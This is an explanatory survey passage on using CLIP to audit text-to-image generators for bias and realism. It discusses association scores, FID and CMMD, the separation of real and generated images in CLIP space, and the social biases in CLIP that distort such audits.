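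Across all 4,705 candidate scenes, the average CLIP lean was −0.003, so by this measure the images had no general tendency towards the stereotype. Two vision-language models then rated how stereotypical every image was. Dai and colleagues kept the 1,831 scenes in which at least one model's ratings showed the neutral images leaning towards the stereotype. In these scenes, the CLIP lean averaged 0.046 and was positive in 67.7 percent of cases, with an effect size of 0.39. CLIP was not used to select these scenes, so the higher average is evidence that it detects some of what the two models detect.

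CLIP agreed only weakly with the two judges on individual images. Its lean correlated at 0.22 with one judge's and 0.25 with the other's, while the judges' leans correlated at 0.45 with each other. Selection probably lowered all three figures by removing many scenes without a stereotype, but it doesn't explain why CLIP agreed with each judge less than the judges agreed with each other. CLIP also did much better on some attributes than others. Its effect size was 0.51 for gender and 0.36 for race, but only 0.08 for age, where one judge found 0.77 and the other 0.05.

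IMPLICIT-Bench also reveals a problem for every method that uses generated images as the reference. Generators don't always follow the prompt. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, 31 percent of the anti-stereotyped prompts also produced the stereotype. Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". If a share $f$ of the "woman" images actually look like the "man" images, then the difference between the two averages shrinks to

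$$
\bar a-\big[(1-f)\,\bar b+f\,\bar a\big]=(1-f)(\bar a-\bar b)
$$

and every association score shrinks by the same factor. A generator that could draw only male movers would have an $f$ of 1 and get a score of zero, the same as an unbiased one. Mandal and colleagues, for instance, took the gender of their reference images from the prompts without checking the pictures. An auditor should look through the reference images first and discard those that don't show what the prompt requested.

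### What the similarity may reflect

Even with correct reference images, these scores share the weakness of image anchors, because they depend on every difference between the two sets of images. If suits are more common in the images for "a man focusing on career" than in those for "a woman focusing on career", a neutral picture of a woman in a suit will score as more male than one of the same woman in a jumper. If the neutral images show equal numbers of men and women but nearly everyone wears a suit, the score can still lean male. An auditor might reasonably count this as a stereotype about careers, but it is a different finding from a shortage of women, which could produce the same score.

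Backgrounds and framing have the same effect. Luccioni and colleagues added "at work" to their identity prompts so that the settings would resemble those in the profession portraits. They also noticed many stereotypical headdresses in the images of Native Americans, which could separate those images from the rest regardless of the faces. The problem is worst for "pleasant" and "unpleasant", which have no fixed appearance. When T2IAT finds that images of gay people lie closer to the unpleasant ones, the cause could be their expressions, the lighting or the colours of the room, each of which would need a different fix.

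People can usually tell such cues apart from the person, but automatic methods, including model judges, often can't. Dai and colleagues describe a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated how strongly it showed a male stereotype at 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, while both model judges rated it 4.

An auditor can test some of these explanations by fixing the suspected cue in every prompt, for instance by adding "in a grey jumper, in front of a white wall". If the association disappears, clothing or background probably caused it. Cropping the images to the faces also tests this, but only for attributes that the face shows. Looking at the neutral images with the highest and lowest scores helps too, because they often make the cue obvious. If the question is how many women the images show, a corrected group share is easier to interpret than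 any association score.

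## What CLIP can show about realism

People call generated images realistic in at least three senses. An image may look like a photograph. A set of images may contain the same mix of things as a set of real ones. Or an image may depict the world accurately, so that a picture of a street in Nairobi shows what such a street looks like. A generator can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, a thousand portraits of engineers may all look like photographs but show only men, leaving out the women in the profession.

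CLIP can give useful evidence about photographic quality and the mix of images, but little about accuracy. Its embeddings also carry traces of how an image was made, which can distort the attribute scores.

### The Fréchet distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images through their embeddings in Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It treats each set of embeddings as a multidimensional bell curve. If the real images have mean $\mu_P$ and covariance $\Sigma_P$, and the generated ones have $\mu_Q$ and $\Sigma_Q$, then

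$$
\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)
$$

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. For one-dimensional embeddings, the formula reduces to $(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2$.

The FID formula also works with CLIP's image embeddings, and the result is often called CLIP-FID. *BRICS* (2023) explains the change by noting that FID can improve without any gain in image quality if a generator's images happen to fit the features that separate ImageNet classes. In the paper's comparison, ProjectedGAN had the best FID of all the methods and the worst CLIP-FID. This is consistent with ProjectedGAN's large attribute divergence in the earlier comparison of face generators.

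Changing the encoder doesn't fix the Fréchet distance formula, however. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) tested the embeddings of 30,000 COCO photographs and found that neither Inception's nor CLIP's were normally distributed. They showed why this matters with a two-dimensional example. A single cluster of points splits into four that move steadily apart, but the overall mean and covariance stay the same, so the computed Fréchet distance from the original cluster remains zero.

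### Maximum mean discrepancy

Jayasumana and colleagues propose to replace both the encoder and the formula. Their measure, CMMD, applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to CLIP embeddings. It starts with a function that gives 1 for identical embeddings and less for distant ones:

$$
k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma=10
$$

CMMD then compares the average closeness within each set with the average closeness between the sets. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the real images and $y$ and $y'$ from the generated ones,

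$$
\text{CMMD}=1000\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\big)
$$

If the real and generated images have the same distribution, a real image and a generated one are on average as close as two real ones, and the result is zero.

Jayasumana and colleagues tested CMMD on Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines each picture over several steps. They compared the full version with one that they stopped early to make its pictures worse. Three people judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts, and they preferred the full version in 92.5 percent of the comparisons. The full version also had the better CMMD score, but the version stopped early had the better FID score.

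| Images from Muse | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 21.40 | 0.721 |
| Stopped early | 18.42 | 0.951 |
| Full version, one in five code entries replaced at random | 18.02 | 1.190 |

The last row comes from a test on pictures that were converted into a compressed code and rebuilt after the code was damaged. FID improved even though the damage was plainly visible. CMMD also gave consistent values with small samples, while FID needed more than 20,000 images because it requires estimating a covariance matrix with about four million entries.

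These are strong arguments against FID as a measure of picture quality. But the human test involved only two versions of one generator, and both used the same random seeds so that the content would match. The test therefore did not measure how CMMD responds to a change in who or what the pictures show.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of realism in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 generators, trained on four collections of photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images, some generated and some from the training data, were real or fake. The human error rate is the share of images they got wrong, so a higher rate means a more convincing generator.

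FID had no strong correlation with the human error rate except on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny images. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but FID frequently ranked GANs above them. On FFHQ faces, diffusion models and GANs were about equally convincing. Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image influence the distance most. When they used Inception features on FFHQ portraits, these parts were typically outside the face, which is a serious flaw in a measure that researchers use to rank face generators.

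The Fréchet distance agreed with human judgments far better when it used CLIP embeddings from the large ViT-L/14 encoder, but not when it used those from the smaller ViT-B/32, so an auditor who reports a "CLIP distance" should name the encoder. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, because CLIP concentrates on a few main objects or features, such as the eyes and lips. They suspect this is because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. This focus is a drawback when judging a whole picture, but it may suit an audit of faces.

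The choice of reference images also matters. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* examined six datasets and found that FID tends to track image quality when the real images lie close together in the embedding space, but can get worse as the generated images improve when the real images are more dispersed. Other encoders and distances gave the same overall result, so using CLIP is unlikely to fully solve the problem. Distances from FFHQ and COCO are not comparable, and even when the distance from one reference set falls, the images still need to be checked by eye.

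### Why a small distance can hide a large bias

CLIP embeddings usually have length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart. With $\sigma$ set to 10, the exponent in $k$ then never exceeds 0.02 in size, and $k$ stays between 0.98 and 1. In so narrow a range the exponential is almost a straight line, $k\approx1-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/200$. Putting this into the formula cancels the spreads and leaves

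$$
\text{CMMD}\approx10\,\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2
$$

For such embeddings, CMMD is therefore little more than the squared distance between the two average embeddings. A value of 0.721 means that the averages are about 0.27 apart. In theory, MMD makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but this makes little difference at this setting. If four clusters of CLIP embeddings moved apart around a fixed average, CMMD would hardly change.

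The approximation also shows how much an attribute bias can add to CMMD. Suppose the average embeddings of men's and women's portraits are 0.3 apart, and a generator shows 80 percent men where the reference set has 50 percent. The generator's average embedding then differs from the reference average by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If nothing else differs, CMMD is 10 × 0.09², or about 0.08. The damaged code in the Muse test added 0.47, nearly six times as much, without any deliberate change in who was shown. A developer who chose between generators by CMMD could easily prefer one with sharper pictures and a much worse gender balance.

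A bias can even reduce the distance between generated images and photographs. If the average embedding of the generated images differs from that of the photographs, and the extra men move it closer, the biased set scores better than a balanced one.

Associations between attributes are even harder to detect. In the earlier example, glasses move from men to women while the numbers of men and glasses stay the same. If gender and glasses each add their own change to an embedding, the average embedding also stays the same, and CMMD is close to zero. The Fréchet distance would reflect the reversal because it includes the covariance, but it would combine the reversal with every other difference between the two sets.

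Stein and colleagues found a similar problem with variety in a real generator, a diffusion model called DiT. They tested it with and without strong guidance, a setting that makes pictures conform more closely to the requested class. With strong guidance, the pictures fooled people more often but varied less within each class. The DINOv2 distance got somewhat worse, as it should, but the guided model still scored very well. They conclude that the distance gives more weight to the quality of the pictures than to their diversity.

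### Realism by region and accuracy

The same averaging can hide poor results for one part of the world. Suppose 10 percent of a set shows homes in one region, their average embedding is 0.5 away from that of real photographs taken there, and all other images match their references perfectly. The CMMD for that region alone would be about 2.5. Across the whole set, the average would move by 0.05 and the CMMD would be about 0.025, a hundred times smaller.

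To compare regions, an auditor should compute a separate distance between generated images and real photographs for each one, using the same number of images each time. CMMD suits this better than FID because a regional reference set may contain only a few hundred photographs. The photographs also need to be similar in kind across regions. If one region's photographs come from cheap phones and another's from professional photographers, polished generated images will probably lie further from the first set, even if they depict both regions equally well.

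Even with good regional references, a small distance doesn't show that the pictures are accurate. A generator could put the wrong script on shop signs or the traffic on the wrong side of the road without moving the average embedding much. Comparing each picture with its prompt is not enough either. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), several CLIP models matched generated pictures to the correct prompt out of 73 more than 86 percent of the time. But the prompts had quite different subjects, and according to the paper, cosine similarity alone may not be enough to rank several pictures made from the same prompt. People who know the place or subject can better judge factual accuracy.

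### How CLIP separates real and generated images

Research on detecting generated images shows that a real and a generated image of the same scene often get different CLIP embeddings, though attribute audits usually assume the embeddings are about the same. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) built a dataset called SynthCLIC to study the difference. They took professional and mobile phone photographs, had Google's Gemini describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four generators: Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The test set has 428 photographs and 1,712 generated counterparts.

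Their detector is a linear classifier trained on the output of CLIP's unmodified image encoder. The table gives its mean average precision, where 1 means that every generated image ranks above every photograph and random ranking gives about 0.5. SynthBuster+ also contains mostly diffusion images, while CNNSpot contains mostly images from older GANs.

| Trained on | Tested on SynthCLIC | Tested on SynthBuster+ | Tested on CNNSpot |
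|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The detector works well on the kind of data it was trained on and often fails elsewhere. Its perfect score on SynthBuster+ may be partly due to the dataset's photographs, many of which are overly bright street scenes of fairly low quality. Willi and colleagues created SynthCLIC to reduce such differences between real and generated images.

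The value of 0.42 is worse than chance. In a further analysis, the detector trained on SynthCLIC gave a random photograph from CNNSpot a higher "synthetic" score than a random generated image about 91 percent of the time. So no single direction in CLIP's space runs from real to generated. The features that distinguish modern diffusion images from photographs are largely unrelated to those that distinguish old GAN images from photographs.

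To find out what the detector responds to, Willi and colleagues used 168 pairs of opposite descriptions that ChatGPT suggested, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". For each pair, they subtracted one text embedding from the other and measured how far each image lay along the resulting direction. The generated images scored higher than their matching photographs on clean framing and clean rendering in low light, and lower on a documentary look and the texture of instant film. The average difference for clean framing was 0.83 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 80 percent of generated images scored higher on clean framing than their matching photographs.

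These scores work much like the paired prompts in an attribute audit, and they contain a great deal of information about where an image came from. A detector that used only the 168 scores ranked a random generated image above a random photograph 83 percent of the time. With the full embedding from CLIP's shared image-text space, the figure was 89 percent. The descriptions concern photography, so scores for beards or gender may not shift as much. Still, the result shows that text-based scores can change with an image's origin even when its subject stays roughly the same.

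The separation can appear without training a detector. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, combined human and AI-generated paintings and found the directions in which their embeddings vary most. The two groups largely separated along these directions, even when the images were converted to greyscale, cropped or greatly reduced in size. Part of the difference may come from what the paintings show, since the two collections don't contain matching pairs.

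Asperti then changed four AI-generated pictures by less than 5 percent of the brightness range at any point. The changes were hardly noticeable to people but moved the embeddings by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two main directions. A program had searched for the most effective changes, so ordinary compression or generation may not have such large effects. Still, two pictures that look alike to an auditor can have quite different CLIP embeddings.

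### Generated images can lie closer to text

A shift between the embeddings of real and synthetic images is most troublesome when it moves images closer to text. In *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025) averaged CLIP's embeddings of 1,000 strings of random letters. For several generators, this average was closer to the embeddings of generated images than to those of real ones. The effect was strongest with image embeddings from an intermediate layer of CLIP, so it is probably weaker in the final embeddings that auditors use.

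Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found a related effect in image search. They merged the five captions of each photograph into one description, generated several images from it with Stable Diffusion, and kept the one most similar to the photograph. When people compared the two images with a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, 46 percent of their answers favoured the photograph, 14 percent favoured the generated image, and the rest were ties.

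Several search models ranked generated images above photographs more often than the reverse. ALIGN, which like CLIP encodes images and text separately, ranked the matching generated image first for 41.6 percent of captions and the matching photograph first for 35.8 percent. For FLAVA, the figures were 61.3 and 8.9 percent, but for BEiT-3 there was no difference. Xu and colleagues did not test CLIP in this comparison, and the results vary too much between models to assume that CLIP is strongly biased towards generated images. They also found that a search model trained partly on generated images was more biased towards them. Encoders trained on recent web pages, which contain many generated pictures, may therefore have a stronger bias than the original CLIP.

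### When the shift looks like an attribute

Let $s$ be the average change in an image's embedding that comes only from its having been generated. The cosine with an attribute phrase then changes by roughly $s\cdot t$. Splitting the phrase's embedding into the average text embedding $\bar t$ and a remainder $t'$, as before, gives

$$
s\cdot t=s\cdot\bar t+s\cdot t'
$$

The term $s\cdot\bar t$ raises or lowers the score for every phrase, as the test with random letters suggests. Subtracting a neutral prompt's score, or comparing two phrases for the same image, removes it. The term $s\cdot t'$ remains because it differs for each attribute. For instance, if generated images tend to look clean and polished, they could score higher for makeup and lower for stubble with no change in the faces.

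Suppose 30 percent of the men in both the real and the generated set have beards. In the photographs, the scores of clean-shaven men average 0 and those of bearded men average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the generated set, the shift lowers every score by 0.3. The mean score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, as it would if half the beards had disappeared. If the auditor instead counts every score above 1 as a beard, the measured share falls from 36 to 30 percent, even though the true share is the same in both sets.

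The full distribution of scores can help distinguish the two explanations. A shift moves all the scores in the same direction, while a real shortage leaves the scores of bearded and clean-shaven men unchanged and alters only the number of each. This works best for attributes such as glasses, where the scores form two separate humps. For other attributes, the auditor can label a few hundred images from each set by hand and compare the scores of only those that show the attribute. If bearded men score lower in the generated set than in the photographs, a shift may explain part of the difference, although the generated men might also have thinner beards.

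### Controls for the shift

As one control, Kim and colleagues used neutrally edited photographs to show that traces of their editing program didn't raise the attribute divergence, but another generator could leave different traces. Putting photographs through a generator's compression step without changing their content may not be enough either. Willi and colleagues review earlier work in which CLIP-based detectors still worked when photographs carried traces of this step, which suggests that CLIP also responds to other differences. Generating new images from captions that state the attribute tests more of the process, as long as someone checks that the attribute appears.

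An auditor who wants to know which of two generators has the larger bias can compare their scores directly. If both generators have the same shift, it cancels in the comparison. The results on CNNSpot show that the shift may not cancel for generators of different kinds, so comparing two diffusion models is safer than comparing a diffusion model with a GAN.

The auditor can also score attributes that appear in neither set, such as a giraffe in a collection of portraits. A consistent difference in the giraffe score can't come from the number of giraffes. This doesn't reveal how much the beard score shifts, but it gives an idea of how large a difference unrelated to an attribute's frequency can be. Both sets should also have the same image size and file format, because earlier work that Jayasumana and colleagues cite found that resizing and compression alone can change FID considerably.

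Measuring the shift with a phrase such as "an AI-generated image" and subtracting it is unreliable, as *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) shows. On a text-based score for generated images, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages all scored higher than real photographs, by 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations. The text embedding apparently reflects the kinds of pictures that people often make with AI. The paper uses real images to measure effects that words can't describe, but according to the paper, these show only how a condition changes the scores of real images. An auditor still has to check some of the generated images by hand.

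## Social biases inside CLIP and how they distort an audit

CLIP's scores depend on who appears in an image, as well as on whether the image is real or synthetic. Two equally good pictures of a doctor can get different scores for "doctor" because one shows a man and the other a woman. An auditor who overlooks this may blame a generator for CLIP's bias, or miss a bias that the generator and CLIP share.

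### Early tests at OpenAI

OpenAI tested CLIP for social biases in the year it released the model. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used face photographs from FairFace and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, such as "white male". The other seven were wrong for every face: three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4 percent of Black people and to no more than 7.6 percent of any other group. But it gave crime-related labels most often to white people, at 24.9 percent, compared with 16.4 percent of Black people and 1.3 percent of East Asians.

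The results depended heavily on the list of labels. CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label to 35 percent of the children aged 3 to 9, but adding the label "child" cut this to 4.3 percent. Zero-shot classification always assigns one of the listed labels, so an audit needs at least one label that fits each person.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test while changing the modality gap. Widening it from 0.82 to 0.97 made offensive labels rarer for every racial group and hardly affected accuracy. Too small a gap led to more crime-related labels, and too large a gap led to more non-human ones. The photographs and candidate labels stayed the same, so an auditor shouldn't assume that error rates measured on one version of CLIP hold for another.

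CLIP can classify gender accurately and still have social biases. In tests by Radford and colleagues, it labelled gender correctly for more than 95 percent of people in every racial group, but it also gave the labels "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and "television presenter" more often to women.

### What the training data explains

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a detection program to find people in the images and a classifier to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million of those people. The classifier labeled about 42 percent as men, 35 percent as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. It couldn't assign a race to more than half. It labeled about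 28 percent as white, four times as many as Black, the next largest group.

Girrbach and colleagues then picked out the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these images was 57 percent higher than their share of LAION-400M as a whole. Black people's share was 51 percent higher, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, and White people's share was 22 percent lower. Girrbach and colleagues say this confirms OpenAI's findings. The gender result does fit, since CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women in OpenAI's test. The race results fit poorly, because White people received those labels most often in that test. The two studies used different photographs, and OpenAI's training data may differ from LAION-400M.

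The evidence on occupations and other social roles is stronger. For each of 2,261 categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues computed the share of women among the LAION-400M images whose captions contained the word. They compared this share with how much more similar the word was, by average cosine similarity, to images of women than to images of men in a CLIP model trained on that dataset. A linear fit explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation between categories, depending on the images used to test CLIP. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on similar data, the training shares explained 63 and 64 percent of the variation in the share of women generated.

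These percentages describe differences between categories, so they don't mean that the data causes two thirds of the bias and the model adds the rest. Suppose a generator doubles every deviation from a 50/50 split, so that 60 percent women becomes 70 and 40 percent becomes 30. The training data would predict its output perfectly, even though the generator amplified every imbalance. The data would also predict the output perfectly if the generator lowered the share of women by ten points in every category.

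The LAION labels come from a fine-tuned SigLIP, so a model related to CLIP was used to label the data that CLIP-like models learn from. Two people checked a sample of 648 images and found no confusion between men and women in the labels. On race, they agreed only moderately with each other, and almost as well with the classifier. Results on how racial bias passes from the data to the models were inconclusive, because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't White.

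### Different biases in images and text

An attribute score depends on both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder, and their biases can differ. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran association tests on each encoder separately. The image embeddings showed a statistically significant association of men with careers and women with family. In the text embeddings, the clearest biases were racial bias and an association between gender and science. The gender-science effect was large and, by the paper's definition of the sign, ran against the usual stereotype, with men closer to the liberal arts. The image embeddings showed a much smaller gender-science effect in the stereotypical direction, which could be chance.

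Other text comparisons follow the stereotypes more closely. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, used CLIP to assign one of 100 occupations to web photographs of men and women from nine world regions. "Beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43 percent of the labels for women. They also measured how strongly CLIP's text encoder linked each occupation with male or female words. An occupation's link with male words correlated at −0.78 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States and at 0.68 with its median salary.

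The bias also generally leans towards men. Kuchlous and colleagues compared the text embeddings of twelve occupations with those of their male and female versions. Nine were closer to the male version, including "teacher" and "librarian", and only "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser" were closer to the female one.

Testing the text encoder alone can't show how CLIP will score images of men and women. To find that out, the auditor has to score real images against the phrases used in the audit.

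### How the bias changes a mean score

Suppose an auditor scores a generator's images for "doctor" and takes the average. If a share $p$ of the images show men, and men and women have average scores $m_1$ and $m_2$, the generator's mean score is

$$
\bar s=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_2
$$

If $m_1$ is higher than $m_2$, a generator can raise its score by drawing more men, without making any picture better.

Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each against both "doctor" and "nurse". On average, men scored 0.020 higher than women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". Since the photographs were the same for both prompts, better pictures of one gender can't explain both results. Clothing might explain part of the gap, for example if more of the men wore white coats.

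| Prompt | Only men | Half men, half women | Only women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.780 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.803 | 0.833 |

A generator that draws only male doctors scores 0.010 higher than a balanced one, and one that draws only female nurses scores about 0.030 higher. By Kuchlous and colleagues' figures, a generator with both stereotypes scores about 2.5 percent higher than a balanced one. They write that this lead is over 5 percent, but that is the lead over a generator with the reverse pattern, all female doctors and all male nurses. Even a 2.5 percent lead could decide a close comparison between two generators.

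The bias has a much larger effect on labels. Scores near 0.8 are too high for raw CLIP cosines, so they have probably been rescaled. If they include CLIPScore's factor of 2.5, the two cosine gaps are 0.008 and 0.024. In a zero-shot choice between "doctor" and "nurse", the gaps add up to 0.032. With the usual multiplier of 100, this makes the odds of the label "doctor" about 25 times as high for a typical man in these photographs as for a typical woman. An auditor who used CLIP to label both gender and occupation could find a strong stereotype in a balanced set.

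The same bias can distort measures of quality. *LightFair* (2025), a method for making generators fairer, measures whether some groups get worse images than others by taking the average difference in CLIPScore between groups. With the figures above, a generator that drew male and female doctors equally well would have a "quality gap" of 0.020, and one that drew women slightly better could appear perfectly fair. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that CLIPScore may also reward gendered wording in captions, even when it is inappropriate.

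### When the mix of groups stops mattering

Kuchlous and colleagues also work out when a mean score avoids this problem. They call a score multiaccurate if its average in every group is within some margin $\alpha$ of the true average, where the true score is how well an image actually matches the prompt. If pictures of men and women truly match "doctor" equally well, a multiaccurate score gives a generator a mean within $\alpha$ of the correct value, whatever mix of men and women it draws. The mix can therefore make two such generators' mean scores differ by at most $2\alpha$.

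CLIP's averages for male and female doctors differ by 0.020, so if the true averages are equal, at least one of CLIP's is off by 0.010 or more. Under the same assumption, the error for "nurse" is at least 0.030. An auditor comparing two generators whose images contain different shares of women shouldn't draw strong conclusions from gaps smaller than these biases can produce.

Checking for multiaccuracy requires true scores, which in practice means human ratings of a fixed set of images. Multiaccuracy is also a fairly weak guarantee because it only concerns averages. Suppose the pictures of each gender range evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality. A score that was right for every picture of a man but gave every picture of a woman 0.5 would have the correct average for both. But a good generator produces mostly pictures that deserve about 0.9, so its pictures of men would get about 0.9 and its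 pictures of women 0.5. Kuchlous and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires the averages to be accurate at each level of true quality.

### The subclass score

As a practical remedy, Kuchlous and colleagues propose the subclass score. Instead of comparing an image $i$ with "doctor", the program compares it with "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the higher score. For a prompt $b$ and a list of attributes $a$, this is

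$$
s_{\text{sub}}(b,i)=\max_a\; s(a+b,\;i)
$$

With the subclass score, images of female doctors no longer score lower just because CLIP places "doctor" closer to men. In their test, the score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed, for both "doctor" and "nurse". They also tried averaging the image embeddings before computing the cosine, hoping the average of a mixed set would be closer to the prompt, but this was about as biased as the ordinary method.

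The subclass score takes little compute and is worth using, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If male doctors score 0.82 with "male doctor" and female doctors score 0.80 with "female doctor", a gap of 0.02 remains. The score also helps only the groups on the list. Covering every combination of two genders and seven racial groups takes 14 prompts, and someone has to decide which attributes make sense for a given prompt. The score also ignores the mix of groups, so a generator that draws only men can get the top score, and the auditor has to report group shares separately.

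### Matched faces

Two occupations are a narrow test. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested CLIP and four reward models, which are programs that developers use to score or improve generated images. They used three collections of matched pictures in which people differ mainly in race or gender. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS place people in jobs and other settings. For each model and prompt, they fitted the regression

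$$
s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\text{error}
$$

after rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the difference between women and men, and $\beta_3$ captures any further difference for particular combinations, such as Black women. If a score measured only how well an image fits the prompt, all three coefficients should be close to zero for matched pictures.

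Occupations produced the largest differences. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps in each model named an occupation. Women tended to score higher in jobs held mostly by women in United States employment data, and men in jobs held mostly by men. The exceptions mostly favoured men, who scored higher than women in many jobs with a female majority, while the reverse did not happen in jobs with a male majority. CLIP also generally ranked pictures of Black people last, although its scores differed less by race than those of some reward models.

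A CLIP score that agrees with employment figures isn't necessarily accurate for an audit. The auditor wants to know whether a generated picture shows a mechanic, and a score that is lower for a woman because few mechanics are women gives the wrong answer. Employment figures are reasonable evidence when someone has to guess a stranger's job from a face. The differences were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, probably because uniforms and settings leave less to guess.

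Some pictures in a matched set also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge, so these details could account for part of a difference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because similar patterns appear across collections.

### Optimising images for CLIP

Abdel Magid and colleagues also examined how raising an image's score changes the person shown. They used generators that turn random noise into an image in one step. For prompts that don't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", they found starting noise that produced a person from a chosen group, then used a program to adjust the noise to raise the score from CLIP or a reward model. With CLIP, 36.2 percent of the images that first showed a non-White person changed to show a White person, and more than 26 percent of those that first showed a woman changed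 to show a man. Images that first showed a White person nearly always still did afterward.

This experiment used one version of CLIP to guide the search for the starting noise, and it also relied on CLIP to compute the score to be raised and to classify who was White. The classification used image anchors made from portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, but because it also depended on CLIP, it was only partly independent of the search. Changes that people hardly notice can move a CLIP embedding a long way, as Asperti's paintings showed, and a program that raises a CLIP score may produce such changes. Some of the 36.2 percent may therefore look much the same to a person before and after.

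Another possible explanation is that the search had pushed the noise towards people whom the generator rarely draws for these prompts, so almost any further change might bring back its usual output. A control test counts against this, because non-White people remained non-White more often when the program lowered the scores instead of raising them. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, and Abdel Magid and colleagues print examples in which the person visibly changes. But human labellers need to check the exact percentage, which they could do by judging a sample of the images before and after the change.

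### When the generator and the auditor share CLIP

CLIP can influence a generator in several ways before an auditor uses it, most directly as the generator's text encoder. Suppose CLIP links "engineer" with men, and a generator that uses its text encoder produces 60 images of men, 20 of women and 20 of people in helmets whose gender is unclear. The auditor's CLIP may label all 20 unclear images as male because of the helmets and building sites. The audit then reports 80 percent men, when splitting the unclear images evenly would give 70. An alignment score can instead hide the bias, because it gives high scores to the images of men as good matches for "engineer" and so counts the stereotype as quality.

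CLIP may also have selected the generator's training data. LAION-400M, for example, includes only images whose captions have a CLIP cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with them. Even a small bias in these scores can skew the data. Suppose pictures captioned "engineer" have an average cosine of 0.31 if they show men and 0.30 if they show women, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. The filter keeps 63 percent of the pictures of men and 50 percent of those of women, so a balanced collection ends up with 56 percent men.

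Reward models are a third route for bias. Two that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested, PickScore and HPS, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. Training a generator with them may pass on biases from both CLIP and those people. In the optimisation test, HPS turned 89.2 percent of the non-White people in the images White.

Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on balanced data to test whether biased prompt embeddings alone can cause biased images. The data contained 12,000 synthetic pictures each of nurses, philosophers and generic people, half of them men and half women. The prompt embeddings came from word2vec, an older language model that places "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Women appeared in 59.6 percent of the images generated for "nurse", 44.6 percent for "philosopher" and 50.4 percent for "person".

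The evidence is too thin to confirm the hypothesis, though Kuchlous and colleagues say it does. After they removed unclear pictures, only 109 nurses and 130 philosophers remained. The split among nurses is about two standard errors from even, and the split among philosophers is well within what chance would produce. The 15-point difference between the two is about 2.3 standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that the embeddings had some effect, but weak evidence of how large the effect is with CLIP. A separate comparison across 146 professions found only a mild correlation between the gender bias of CLIP's text embeddings and that of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. That comparison was also circular, because CLIP labelled the gender of the people in the images.

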